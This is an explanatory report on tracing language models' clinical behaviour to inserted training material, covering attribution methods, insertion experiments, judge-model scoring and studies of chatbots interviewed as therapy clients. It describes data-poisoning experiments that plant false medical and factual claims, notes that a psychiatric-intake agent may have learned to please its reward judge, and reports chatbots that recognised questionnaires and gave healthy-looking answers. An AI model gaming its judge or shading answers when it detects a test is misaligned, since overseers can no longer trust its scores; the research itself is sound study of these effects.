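# Tracing a language model's clinical behaviour to material inserted in its training data

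## What is traced, and what counts as an origin

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It learns its writing habits from the text developers train it on. In training data attribution, researchers start from something a model wrote, or from a way it tends to behave, and score the training documents by how much each contributed. This has a practical use in medicine and psychotherapy, where developers deliberately train models on clinical text and need to know what effect it had.

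In an invented example, a developer adds 2,000 therapy transcripts to a general-purpose model's training data. Afterwards the model does two things it rarely did before. When given a description of a client, it names the client's "defences", the psychodynamic term for the habits by which people keep painful feelings out of awareness. It also uses bodily metaphors, such as grief sitting in the chest or anger sticking in the throat. The question is which transcripts, if any, caused these changes.

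This set-up is common. *Graph2Counsel* (2026) describes separate copies of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each trained on a different set of counselling dialogues. One set contains 28,434 client utterances, each paired with a counsellor's reply.

The transcripts are *inserted material*, meaning text that someone deliberately adds to a training set, knowing its content and amount. The habit of naming defences is a *clinical pattern*, a regularity that a clinician would recognise. Clinical patterns include both how a model behaves as a clinician or adviser and symptom-like talk about itself, such as constant self-reproach. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) covers both. It reports that the model responded appropriately throughout 94 per cent of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, against 64 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, and it contains a clinical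 psychiatrist's assessment of the model. The way a model counsels can change without a change in how it describes itself.

The bodily metaphors belong to *articulation*, meaning how a model words an answer, not what it recommends. When a model names a defence, the label is articulation, but the judgement that a client is avoiding something is part of the assessment.

### Where material enters a model

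Developers train a model in stages, and text can enter at each one. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large, general collection of text. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on two passes through 160 billion tokens of English web text. Continued pretraining does the same with a narrower collection, such as textbooks. Fine-tuning trains the model on examples of the exchanges the developer wants. It often uses a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix and a rank of 16, the correction has 64,000 adjustable numbers, compared with four million in W.

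In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely, so the model can develop a habit without a document to imitate. The weights stay fixed at inference, when people use the finished model, but the answer still depends on the prompt, including any passages that software looks up and adds to it.

In *coTherapist*, Adhikary, Rawat and Chakraborty (2026) put a one-billion-parameter Llama model through several of these steps and described its voice after each. Continued pretraining on textbooks, from a psychotherapy collection of about 800 million tokens, gave it clinical vocabulary and a rather academic tone. LoRA fine-tuning on therapists' turns in counselling dialogues made it warm and first-person, but less factually detailed. Adding three retrieved passages to the prompt made its answers accurate and dry. These descriptions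 are the developers' impressions rather than counts over repeated training runs. A phrase in the model's answers could come from the original pretraining, the textbooks, the dialogues, a retrieved page, or the instruction to act as a co-therapist, which every version received.

The training method matters as well as the text. *The Thinking Therapist* (Tahir, 2025) used synthetic transcripts of acceptance and commitment therapy to train versions of a three-billion-parameter model, either by plain imitation or by odds ratio policy optimisation, which contrasts a preferred reply with a rejected one. A judge model (a language model that scores another's answers against a written standard) rated the contrast-trained versions higher on fidelity to the therapy and on empathy than both the versions trained by imitation and the original model. So when a behaviour is traced to the transcripts, its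 origin is the transcripts together with the training procedure.

### Presence, support and contribution

"Where did this come from?" combines three questions, which are called presence, support and contribution in this report. Presence is whether the content is in the training data. Support is whether a document supports the answer, or at least resembles it. Contribution is whether the answer would have differed if the document had been absent.

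Measuring a term's presence in training data requires deciding which uses count. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, searched open training collections for clinical abbreviations such as "CA", which can mean cancer or California. They therefore sampled up to 500 matching documents per term and had GPT-4o judge which used the clinical sense. They estimate that only one document in Dolma, a 4.5-terabyte collection, uses "HKS" for the heel-knee-shin test, an abbreviation that occurs 6,457 times in one set of hospital discharge notes. "Defence" is also ambiguous, since it is used in law and football too. Jia and colleagues also found that models interpret frequent jargon more accurately, but this correlation doesn't show whether the documents containing the jargon contributed to that accuracy.

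*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives a range of tests for whether a source supports an answer, from a word-for-word match through paraphrase to entailment, where the answer follows logically from the source. None of the tests involves the model, so the same sources would corroborate the same sentence if a different model had written it.

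Resemblance to a model's answer is even weaker evidence that a document is its origin. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, trained models on 3,537 made-up encyclopaedia articles and wrote "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic, names and style but delete or alter the facts needed to answer a question. A similarity search should rank an anti-document highly even though it doesn't support the answer. Li and colleagues look for supporting documents, and treat influence on the model as a separate, complementary question about cause.

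In the transcript case, each of the three can hold without the others. Suppose a client avoids talking about his father, and the model tells him that changing the subject is a defence.

| One transcript among the 2,000 | Is the term "defence" present? | Does it support the answer? | Does it contribute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A client worries about his lawyer's defence in court | Only as a string of letters | No | No |
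| A therapist points out that a client changes the subject whenever his father comes up, and never uses the term | No | Yes | No, if hundreds of other sessions contain similar remarks |
| A therapist uses almost the model's own words, as do therapists in hundreds of other sessions | Yes | Yes | No, for the same reason |
| A therapist puts a label on everything a client does, in other terms and about another problem, as in no other session | No | No | Yes, if the model labels less without it |

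Deleting one exact text from the training data may remove very little of what a model can learn about it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages that a model could finish word for word from the first half. They deleted every exact occurrence of these passages from the data and trained again from scratch, but the new model still completed about 40 per cent of them. Some had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data, some survived as shorter fragments, and some were predictable anyway, such as counting sequences. A stricter filter, which also removed partial matches, brought the figure down to about 1 per cent. The passages that models memorise are often of a kind that exists in many copies. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found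 that those memorised from the pretraining data of OLMo-2-1B, an openly documented model, were especially software licences and other boilerplate.

Chang and colleagues found a gap between support (whether a passage states a fact) and contribution (whether it raises the model's probability of giving that fact as an answer). Ordinary word-matching search was better at finding passages that support a fact, while their gradient-based method was better at finding passages that contribute to the answer. Some of the contributing passages never state the fact and only strengthen an expectation, for example about which names are common. The gap narrowed as models and training sets grew, but it had not closed at eight billion parameters. They tested influence by training the model for one extra step on the passage at the end of training, which is a much weaker test than retraining the model without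 the passage.

### Contribution as a difference between models

Of the three, contribution is the one that bears on "which transcripts did it", and it needs a definition exact enough to test. Let D be the training set and z a document in it. Let s be the seed, meaning the random starting state and data order of a training run, and M(D, s) the model that results. Let B be a score for the behaviour, say the percentage of answers to 500 fixed client descriptions that name a defence. The contribution of z is then

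$$C(z)=\mathbb{E}_s\big[B(M(D,s))\big]-\mathbb{E}_s\big[B(M(D\setminus z,\,s))\big],$$

the expected score of models trained with the document minus the expected score of models trained without it, each averaged over seeds. The same formula works if z stands for a group of documents, such as all 2,000 transcripts.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, estimated a closely related quantity. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the documents, so each document was in the training data of about 100 models and absent for about 300. They then compared how accurately the two groups predicted the document's tokens. The difference was 0.65 for an announcement entirely in capitals, but only 0.04 for a formulaic notice about stock options, because near-copies of the notice stayed in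 the data when it was left out. For a clinical pattern, the developer scores answers about new clients instead of predictions of the withheld text. Zhang and colleagues extend their measure in that direction by estimating how training on one document affects the prediction of another.

The effect is averaged over training runs because the same data can yield a different model when the starting weights and batches differ. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore treat a run as one draw from a distribution of possible models. *TRAP* (2026) notes that subtraction cancels whatever a model would have learned from the rest of the data, but that a single pair of models is noisy. An average can also hide a change in the spread between runs. In a toy regression, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training example whose removal shifted the average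 prediction modestly but greatly widened that spread. Similarly, a transcript could in principle make the habit of naming defences more consistent from run to run while hardly changing its average.

An average over seeds describes a training recipe, whereas a developer usually wants to know about the one model already in use. *MAGIC* (2025) distinguishes the two and proposes fixing all the randomness in training, so that only the data can change the result. The answer then applies to that individual model and may not hold for one trained with a different seed.

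Tracing a behaviour to single transcripts can take far more training runs than tracing it to the whole set, as an invented example shows. Suppose the model names a defence in 31 per cent of answers when trained with the transcripts and in 9 per cent without them, and that changing only the seed moves the figure by about 3 points (one standard deviation). A run or two on each side is enough to detect the 22-point gap. If 2,000 transcripts contributed equally, each would account for 0.011 points, and measuring that with a standard error half its size would take roughly 600,000 training runs per side. The contributions may not be equal, though. If any 200 of the transcripts were enough to produce the whole habit, removing one would change nothing, while removing all of them would still lower the figure by 22 points. The habit could then be traced to the set but not to any particular transcript.

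Insertion experiments mostly test the whole set of inserted documents together. They compare the model trained on the set with a control model trained in the same way, either without the set or with neutral text in its place. For single documents, researchers instead use influence scores, which estimate from gradients the effect of giving one document slightly more weight in training.

Dataset records do not establish whether a source contributed to an output either. *Provenance* in the broad sense is the record or reconstruction of where something in an output came from, but in data governance it often means a register of a dataset's sources and licences. Adhikary and colleagues keep such a catalogue, listing each item's source family, type of therapy and disorder. A register can show that a manual was included and, if it covers licences, whether the developer had the right to use it, but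 not whether the manual altered any answer. Adhikary and colleagues' web application also displays the passages retrieved for each response, which a clinician can check. The response's warm tone came from fine-tuning and cannot be traced this way.

### Concentrated and diffuse behaviour

Suppose one web page gives a drug dose as 50 milligrams when the correct dose is 5, and a model repeats the 50. This behaviour is concentrated, in that a single answer displays it and a single page may account for it. A model retrained without that page should give the correct dose.

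Diffuse behaviour is a small shift across many answers that draws on many documents. For example, all of a model's answers might become slightly more pessimistic, with "may improve" sometimes replacing "usually improves". No single answer is evidence of the change, because the earlier model also wrote such sentences.

A real case near the concentrated end began in early 2024, when researchers in Gothenburg invented an eye disease called bixonimania. They planted it in two blog posts and two preprints (Smithsonian Magazine, *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*). The OECD's incident report *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) names ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the chatbots that passed it on as real. With so few original sources, support is easy to establish. The stage is harder to establish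 because a chatbot with web search can repeat a page it never trained on, so repetition alone does not prove that the planted texts changed any model's weights.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) gives some evidence for the contrast inside large training sets. It compared influence scores for factual and reasoning questions, using samples of 2.5 billion pretraining tokens. On factual questions, single documents tended to have more influence, and whether a sample contained the important ones depended more on chance. On reasoning questions, the models drew on a more general set of documents and relied on each one less. A therapeutic manner seems closer to a procedure than to a fact, but the comparison with clinical behaviour is only an analogy, because the reasoning was mathematical and the scores are estimates.

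A behaviour that is visible in a single answer may still have many sources. Jia and colleagues looked for disputed medical claims, such as a link between vaccines and autism, and found that a non-negligible share of documents supported some of them. A model that repeats one such false claim in one answer may therefore be drawing on many pages. In the transcript case, a clinician can point to the sentence in which the model names a defence, but the sources may be 2,000 sessions of therapists saying similar things, as well as psychoanalytic writing in the pretraining data. The bodily metaphors are harder both to detect in a single answer and to trace to a source. "A weight on your chest" was ordinary English before the transcripts were added, and only a count over many answers can show that the model now uses it more.

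## Measuring clinical patterns and wording in a model's answers

A developer who adds therapy transcripts to a model's training data may feel that the model now "sounds more clinical". To compare it with a control model, the developer needs a score that other people could reproduce. The earlier example used 500 fixed client descriptions and measured the percentage of the model's answers that named a defence.

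### From an impression to a score

Both models should get the same client descriptions, and neither should have trained on them, because a high score might otherwise reflect only memorization of a transcript. Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, discarded training cases that shared too many short character sequences with their test cases. Such a filter catches near-copies but could miss a thoroughly reworded case.

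A model normally draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so one prompt can produce many different answers. If the true rate of naming a defence is 20 per cent, an estimate from 500 independent answers has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. Ten answers to each of fifty descriptions usually give a less precise estimate, because answers to the same description tend to be alike. Sampling more answers also does not reduce the variation between training seeds.

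A rubric, or written scoring standard, specifies in advance how to score doubtful cases, such as an answer that points out a client's avoidance without calling it a defence. If the rubric scores the observation and the label separately, the developer can tell a change in the model's wording from a change in its assessment. Raters score the answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote them.

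Two raters can agree often by luck. If each marks a random 10 per cent of answers as naming a defence, they will agree on 82 per cent of answers, mostly because both say no. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater says yes. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when the raters agree only as often as expected by chance, so the two random raters get 0 even though they agree on 82 per cent of answers.

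A judge model can score thousands of answers cheaply, but the developer has to check its scores against clinicians' scores. Judge models can give higher scores to answers that are long or written in a familiar style, so it also helps to repeat the scoring with another company's model.

### Counting words and measuring their probabilities

Wording needs its own measures because a model can adopt a therapist's vocabulary without changing its advice. The simplest measure is the number of terms from a chosen list per 1,000 words. Counting terms per answer is less reliable because longer answers have room for more terms. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) interviewed chatbots as if they were psychotherapy clients and counted themes per answer. They requested six to ten sentences in one interview style and eight to twelve in the others, so differences in the counts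 between styles may partly reflect answer length.

Some habits of wording are easy to count because a text search can find every instance. For example, Eleos AI Research, which assessed Claude Mythos Preview for Anthropic's system card, found that the model usually hedges when it talks about its experiences, most often with the phrase "something that functions like". Metaphorical uses of "chest" are harder to count because a search would also return chest infections. A rater has to pick out the metaphors, much as Jia and colleagues had to judge ambiguous abbreviations.

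A list of terms can miss content that a model expresses in other words. In one condition, Khadangi and colleagues forbade the chatbots to mention training, developers and related ideas. The share of answers containing explicit training terms fell from 17.1 to 1.1 per cent. Paraphrases of the same ideas appeared in 29.1 per cent of answers, compared with 22.3 per cent without the ban, a difference that could be due to chance. Themes of punishment or shame hardly changed (44.0 per cent with the ban, 42.3 per cent without). A developer who searched only for the listed terms would have concluded that the subject had almost disappeared.

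With access to a model's token probabilities, the developer can measure a shift in wording without collecting any answers. Take n fixed openings x₁ to xₙ, such as "When I think about him, I feel it in my", and a word w, such as "chest". The average shift is

$$\Delta(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\log p_{\text{inserted}}(w\mid x_i)-\log p_{\text{control}}(w\mid x_i)\Big].$$

If the probability of "chest" after one opening is 0.10 in the control model and 0.15 in the model trained on the transcripts, that opening contributes log 1.5, or about 0.41. The developer would need roughly 700 sampled completions from each model to detect the same difference reliably by counting. The developer can also measure some comparison words that the transcripts should not affect, to avoid mistaking a general change in style for a specific one.

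This method can show a large shift that has little effect on what users read, because the model may seldom produce such a sentence in free conversation. It also requires access that outsiders often lack. Khadangi and colleagues used the ordinary consumer versions of the chatbots, so they could work only with the text.

### A model as clinician: psychiatric intake

Schmidgall and colleagues trained Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, to conduct a first psychiatric interview by text, which included taking a history, ranking the possible diagnoses and proposing a plan. Another language model played the patients. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored each complete interview, and these scores were the reward for reinforcement learning. The researchers then compared the trained agent with the untrained base model, giving both the same instructions and tools.

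The main test has 127 simulated cases. A panel of 54 psychiatrists checked them for realism, diagnostic coherence and other qualities, with three reviewers per case. The reviewers' agreement was 0.93 on Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa that is more stable when nearly all verdicts are the same. This figure covers only the quality of the cases, so it does not show that raters would agree on how well a model conducted an interview.

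In each case the simulated patient holds back important facts until the interviewer builds enough trust or asks the right question. The judge scored 28 items, and the trained agent averaged 0.706 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.379 for the base model. The gain was largest for alliance and communication (0.827 against 0.321) and smallest for documentation (0.689 against 0.647). The trained agent still left out at least one critical question in 60.6 per cent of interviews, compared with 96.9 per cent for the base model.

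These scores come from the same model family that supplied the reward during training, so the agent may partly have learned to write answers that a Gemini judge scores highly. Schmidgall and colleagues therefore repeated the scoring with an OpenAI judge, GPT-5.6-Luna. On a composite score that subtracts penalties for errors such as invented facts, the trained agent's lead was 0.270 with the Gemini judge and 0.165 with the OpenAI judge. The composite also involves squaring, which enlarges differences between high scores, so these figures are better evidence that the agent improved than of how many times better it became.

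Psychiatrists' ratings provide stronger evidence. In 60 of the cases, 32 psychiatrists played the patients and talked to both models. A separate group of 15 psychiatrists scored the transcripts without knowing which model had produced them. They rated the trained agent higher in 46 of the 60 pairs and gave it an average of 3.04 on a five-point scale of clinical skills, against 2.32 for the base model. Blinding was imperfect for the psychiatrists playing patients, because the trained agent typically took 60 turns and the base model 8. But across cases, the difference in length did not correlate significantly with the gain in the independent psychiatrists' scores.

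Schmidgall and colleagues also had the Gemini judge score the transcripts the psychiatrists had scored, which shows how far a judge can stand in for a clinician. Among interviews by the same model, the rank correlation between judge and psychiatrists was a moderate 0.57 to 0.58. They agreed on which interview in a pair was better in 41 of 60 cases (68.3 per cent). Because both usually preferred the trained agent, the agreement expected by chance was 72.2 per cent, which gives a kappa of −0.14.

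Kappa understates agreement when verdicts are this lopsided, and applying the AC1 formula to the same 60 pairs gives about 0.57. But the raw counts suggest a real weakness in the judge, which preferred the trained agent in all 14 pairs where the psychiatrists did not.

The apparent size of the gain also depended on who played the patient and who scored. The table gives this size as d_z, the average difference within pairs divided by the standard deviation of those differences.

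| Patient | Scorer | Trained agent's advantage (d_z) |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist | Psychiatrist | 0.71 |
| Psychiatrist | Judge model | 1.48 |
| Language model | Judge model | 2.11 |

All three arrangements favour the same model, so a developer could use an automated test to detect that a model has changed and in which direction. But the test did badly at locating the change. With simulated patients, the judge's estimate of the gain in each case had almost no correlation with the psychiatrists' (0.09). This is a serious problem for tracing, because a developer has to know which answers changed before connecting them to particular documents. It is unclear how much of the disagreement is due to error by the judge, because only one psychiatrist scored each transcript and nobody knows how closely two would have agreed.

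A separate set of 256 cases tested safety, with patients who hide a crisis, invent symptoms or push for unsuitable drugs. According to an automated rubric, the trained agent failed to recommend urgent or emergency care in a life-threatening crisis (under-triage) in 12.9 per cent of these cases, against 30.5 per cent for the base model. The trained agent also missed fewer warning signs of acute harm (6.2 per cent against 10.9) and recommended fewer dangerous treatments (0.8 per cent against 6.2). Many of its remaining failures were questions it never asked. Counting words or phrases cannot detect these omissions, since an interview in which the agent never asks about suicide may contain no objectionable sentence.

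The agent improved even though Schmidgall and colleagues added no medical texts for it to imitate. So a developer who adds transcripts and changes the reward at the same time cannot attribute a better interview to the transcripts.

### Models as therapy clients: PsAIch

Khadangi and colleagues' PsAIch protocol, first posted in December 2025 and revised in July 2026, measures how models describe themselves. The researchers first told ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini that they were therapy clients and asked them open questions about early experiences, relationships and fears, then gave them standard psychological questionnaires. Gemini compared the people who fine-tuned it to strict parents and called the effects of safety corrections "algorithmic scar tissue". The prompts had not suggested such a story.

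The questionnaire scores depended on whether a model got the questions one at a time or all at once. The GAD-7 has seven questions about anxiety and a maximum score of 21, and in people a score of 10 or more indicates at least moderate anxiety. ChatGPT in its Extended Thinking mode scored 12 when it got the questions one at a time and 0 when it got them all at once. Its score on a worry questionnaire dropped from the maximum, 80, to the minimum, 16. Gemini 3.0 Pro's GAD-7 score instead rose from 15 to 19.

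Khadangi and colleagues link the low scores to the chatbots recognising the test. When given a complete questionnaire, ChatGPT and Grok often identified it and then gave healthy-looking answers. Recognition can't be the whole explanation, because in a later experiment the chatbots named the GAD-7 in all 100 sessions and many still reported severe anxiety.

That experiment tested four interviewer styles in 25 sessions each, always giving the GAD-7 one question at a time. The average score was 13.1 with a warm, supportive therapist, 14.0 with a cognitive therapist who had the chatbot restate each answer in more balanced terms, and 0.04 with a neutral interviewer. In the fourth style, called "boundary", every chatbot that gave numbers scored 0. Scores reached the moderate or severe range in 80 per cent of warm sessions, 96 per cent of cognitive sessions, and none of the others.

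The styles differed in more than warmth, however. In the boundary prompt, the researchers told the model to state clearly if it would be misleading to present itself as having feelings, and then to describe its functional constraints without diagnostic language. The chatbots may therefore have scored zero largely because they followed instructions. Even so, changing the prompt moved the average by about 13 points out of 21 without any change to the weights. If researchers used different prompts for the two models in an insertion experiment, they could easily mistake the effect of the prompts for an effect of the inserted text.

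The wider set of experiments, 525 sessions in all, counts eleven themes in the model's answers, such as shame, replaceability and pressure from evaluation. Coders did not know the experimental condition and had to support every positive code with a verbatim passage, but Khadangi and colleagues report no figure for agreement between coders. The total also mixes distress with ordinary technical description, because statements about training or the model's limits count as themes. Emotional themes fell from 1.78 per answer in the warm style to 0.27 in the boundary style, while technical themes rose from 1.99 to 2.74. Separate counts for the two groups are more informative, because a model can have a fairly high total from accurately explaining its training, without any symptom-like talk.

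Khadangi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots have a stable tendency to organise their self-descriptions around training, evaluation and constraint. Asking each question in a fresh chat made little difference to the total, which is fairly convincing evidence that the pattern does not depend on earlier answers influencing later ones in a long conversation. It is much weaker evidence against role play, because every fresh chat began with the same role instructions. The themes also appeared in a performance review, without a therapist, but there the researchers asked the model to discuss the failures it worries about and how it handles pressure, which directly invites several of the themes.

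Claude declined the client role in the initial round, which was separate from the 525 sessions. It said it had no feelings, refused to treat the questionnaires as measures of an inner life, and redirected the concern to the user. So not every chatbot describes itself in symptom-like terms when asked.

### A psychiatrist's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview

Claude models do not always refuse to discuss themselves in this way. For the Claude Mythos Preview system card, an external psychiatrist talked with an early version of the model for about 20 hours, using a psychodynamic approach, which looks for hidden conflicts and defences. The psychiatrist described a "relatively healthy neurotic organization", with exaggerated worry, self-monitoring and compulsive compliance. The model's main concerns were aloneness and discontinuity, uncertainty about identity, and a felt need to perform and earn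 its worth. These overlap with the themes in PsAIch, although the model, interviewer and method were all different.

Twenty hours of conversation with one clinician give a rich description, but no number for comparing models. The psychiatrist therefore also wrote 475 prompts, each needing a single answer. Of these, 400 were emotionally charged and meant to provoke one of eight defences, such as denial or intellectualisation, and 75 were controls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers with a clinical rubric. This test measures defences in the model's own answers, whereas the developer in the running example counts defences that a model attributes to clients.

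The judge found a defence in 2 per cent of Claude Mythos Preview's answers, compared with 15 per cent for Claude Opus 4, 11 per cent for Opus 4.1, and 4 per cent for both Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The drop from 15 to 2 per cent is far too large to be sampling noise, but the drop from 4 to 2 per cent is less certain. If the percentages refer to the 400 test prompts, that is about 16 answers versus 8, and another round of sampling could change the difference noticeably. The judge belongs to the same model family as the models it scored, and the card gives no figure for its agreement with the psychiatrist. Anthropic calls the assessments exploratory and does not treat the psychodynamic terms as evidence that the model's processes are like a person's.

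### Internalised narratives or therapy transcripts?

The first version of PsAIch led to a dispute about where such self-descriptions come from. *Nature* ran a news article on it, which in.gr's *Τι συμβαίνει όταν η ΑΙ κάθεται στο ντιβάνι της ψυχανάλυσης;* (2026) and Ildenaro.it's *Ricerca, la "psicoterapia" ai chatbot?* summarise in Greek and Italian. Khadangi and colleagues argued that the chatbots had formed "internalised narratives" about themselves. Several researchers told *Nature* they disagreed. Andrey Kormilitzin of the University of Oxford said that the answers reflect the therapy transcripts in the models' training data and do not reveal hidden states.

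The Decoder's *AI models score off the charts on psychiatric tests* lists four reasons the researchers gave for seeing more than role play. The stories were coherent across questions, matched the questionnaire scores, differed between models, and stayed recognisable when the prompts changed. All four are compatible with Kormilitzin's explanation. A model that has learned how clients talk from many therapy transcripts should also be coherent, and should give anxious answers to an anxiety questionnaire while playing an anxious client. Differences between models could come from different training texts, or from fine-tuning that encourages one chatbot to play along and another to decline.

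His explanation accounts for why a chatbot can sound like a client, but not for why these chatbots keep returning to training, evaluation and replacement when clients in transcripts talk about so much else. The obvious reply is that a model asked for its life story has little other biography to use. The current version of PsAIch moves closer to the critics' view by accepting that training data contains therapy blogs, trauma memoirs and case studies from which a model could build such a story, and by making no claim about a particular internal representation. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the recurring themes need an explanation beyond the available texts and the prompt.

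Neither PsAIch nor the psychiatrist's assessment can settle this, because both studied finished models and changed only the conversation. Nobody inserted therapy transcripts into the training data, removed them, or trained a control model. The Mythos Preview card reports that Eleos found the model's statements about itself closely follow the "Claude's nature" section of Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how the company wants Claude to behave. In the terms used earlier, this is good evidence of support, and contribution is plausible because Anthropic trains Claude towards the constitution's values. But this finding can't settle the question either, because it doesn't include a comparison with a model trained without that section.

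Researchers who fine-tune models to produce depression-like language change the training text, and a search of an open training set can show whether labels such as "internalized shame" occur there. To test Kormilitzin's claim directly, someone would have to train matched models with and without therapy transcripts, over several seeds, and ask both the PsAIch questions. If the transcripts contribute, models trained without them should have lower GAD-7 scores in the warm and cognitive interview styles. With a neutral interviewer the score is already close to zero, so a developer who used only neutral prompts could wrongly conclude that the transcripts had no effect.

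## Insertion experiments with medical material

Insertion experiments compare models trained with and without known material, which neither PsAIch nor the psychiatrist's assessment did. Their value depends on how well the two sets of models are matched in other respects.

### Designing the comparison

A developer with 4,000 therapy transcripts can insert a random 2,000 and draw the test clients from the rest. This keeps the test cases out of the training data, and the two halves differ only by chance. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) used random selection on a larger scale. They pretrained pairs of models at two sizes, one and eight billion parameters, and gave one model in each pair extra texts such as book passages, biographies and test questions. They randomly chose whether each text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Otherwise, the most repeated texts might also have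 been the simplest, and it would have been unclear whether repetition or simplicity made the model remember them. Wei and colleagues also searched the original training set for documents that matched the extra texts, and removed 7,540 of them. A developer who skips this step won't know how many near-copies of the inserted transcripts were already in the training data.

Testing several doses, or amounts of inserted material, helps because chance is unlikely to produce an effect that grows steadily with the dose. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two open models on medical advice and varied the subtly harmful share from none to all, so only the quality of the advice differed between versions. Kaplan also ran a null test, which compares two independent sets of answers from the same model and should find no difference.

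Test settings can affect how a model's conduct changes with the share of harmful advice in its training data. With step-by-step reasoning on, the general conduct of one of Kaplan's models barely changed until 90 per cent of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its conduct changed steadily as the share rose.

The effect of inserted text also depends on when it appears in training. In *Hubble*, models could forget inserted texts that appeared in only one phase of pretraining. So 2,000 transcripts inserted near the start of pretraining may leave less trace than the same 2,000 inserted at the end, and a control model should get its substitute text at the same points.

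A control model needs to be trained on substitute text because extra training changes a model whatever the text contains. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a nine-billion-parameter model on text with a false statement about the spleen. Its score on MMLU, a test of 14,042 questions across 57 subjects, fell 8.0 points below that of the original model. But a model trained on matching text with the true statement scored only 0.2 points higher. Almost all of the loss therefore came from the extra training, but with only the original model for comparison, researchers would have attributed it to the false statement.

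Different substitutes answer different questions. In the transcript case, the developer could choose among these:

| What the control model gets | What its difference from the transcript-trained model measures |
|---|---|
| No extra text | The transcripts and the extra training together |
| Ordinary prose of the same length, at the same points | Therapy dialogue, including its format and tone |
| Other therapy transcripts, in which nobody labels defences | The specific content of the inserted transcripts |
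| The same transcripts with the labels edited out | The labels alone |

Tian and Rizoiu used two such controls in a study of false claims about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Facebook posts had claimed more than 180 arrests for arson, but police had charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained one set of models on the posts, another on corrected versions, and a third on neutral text, with the text at the same positions and the same number of tokens each time. They then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, and two annotators scored the answers without knowing which model had written them. Claims of arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on the false posts, compared with 3 of 36 after corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Ten of the twelve prompts never mentioned arson, and 13 of the 15 claims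 came in answers to those prompts.

The study also varied the claim's number and wording independently. Posts with the misleading wording led models to assert arson arrests even when the posts gave the correct number, 24. A developer could likewise vary whether therapists in the transcripts point out avoidance and whether they call it a defence.

The three training runs on the false posts produced the claim in 5, 2 and 8 of 12 answers. A single run could have shown anything from a weak effect to a strong one. Even fixing the seed doesn't remove all the variation. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) repeated the same stretch of training from the same starting state, with the same documents in the same order, and still got different results. They attribute this to noise from spreading the computation across many processors.

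Test prompts have to elicit the behaviour itself. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false capitals, with 1,000 statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" for each altered fact. On direct questions, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8 to 100 per cent of cases. The researchers then used a fixed rule to pick one of eight city cards, based only on the model's yes-or-no answers about groups of cities. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training. Some facts that a model still got right on direct questions also led to wrong card picks. Similarly, a developer who asks the model to define a psychological defence learns whether it knows the term, but learns little about how often it uses the term with a new client.

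Testing several doses, controls and seeds can take dozens of training runs. To save compute, *Train Once, Answer All* combines ten insertion experiments in one run of 210 billion tokens. However, one insertion could change the result of another. In a follow-up test with continued pretraining, such interactions were negligible, but the experiments involved things like particular facts and memorised passages. Two insertions that both change a model's tone seem more likely to interfere with each other.

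### A worked estimate

Suppose the developer trains four control models without the transcripts and four models with them, each on a different seed. This time the effect is smaller than in the earlier example. The control models name a defence in 18, 22, 20 and 24 per cent of answers, and the models with transcripts in 27, 31, 25 and 33 per cent. The averages are 21 and 29, so the estimated effect is 8 percentage points. Its standard error comes from the variance between runs, which is 6.7 for the controls and 13.3 for the others:

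$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{6.7}{4}+\frac{13.3}{4}}\approx 2.2.$$

Four runs per condition allow only a rough estimate of the variation between runs, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 2 to 14 points. The interval excludes zero, which is reasonable evidence that adding the transcripts raises the rate.

The calculation treats each training run as one observation. If each model answered 500 prompts, pooling the answers and comparing 2,000 with 2,000 would give a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is too small because it ignores the differences between runs.

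Using the same four seeds for both sets of models can make the estimate more precise. If the figures above are in seed order, the differences within pairs are 9, 9, 5 and 9 points, and the standard error falls to 1.0. The gain depends on each seed affecting both models in a pair similarly, and the noise that Nadkarni and colleagues found limits how similar the effects can be.

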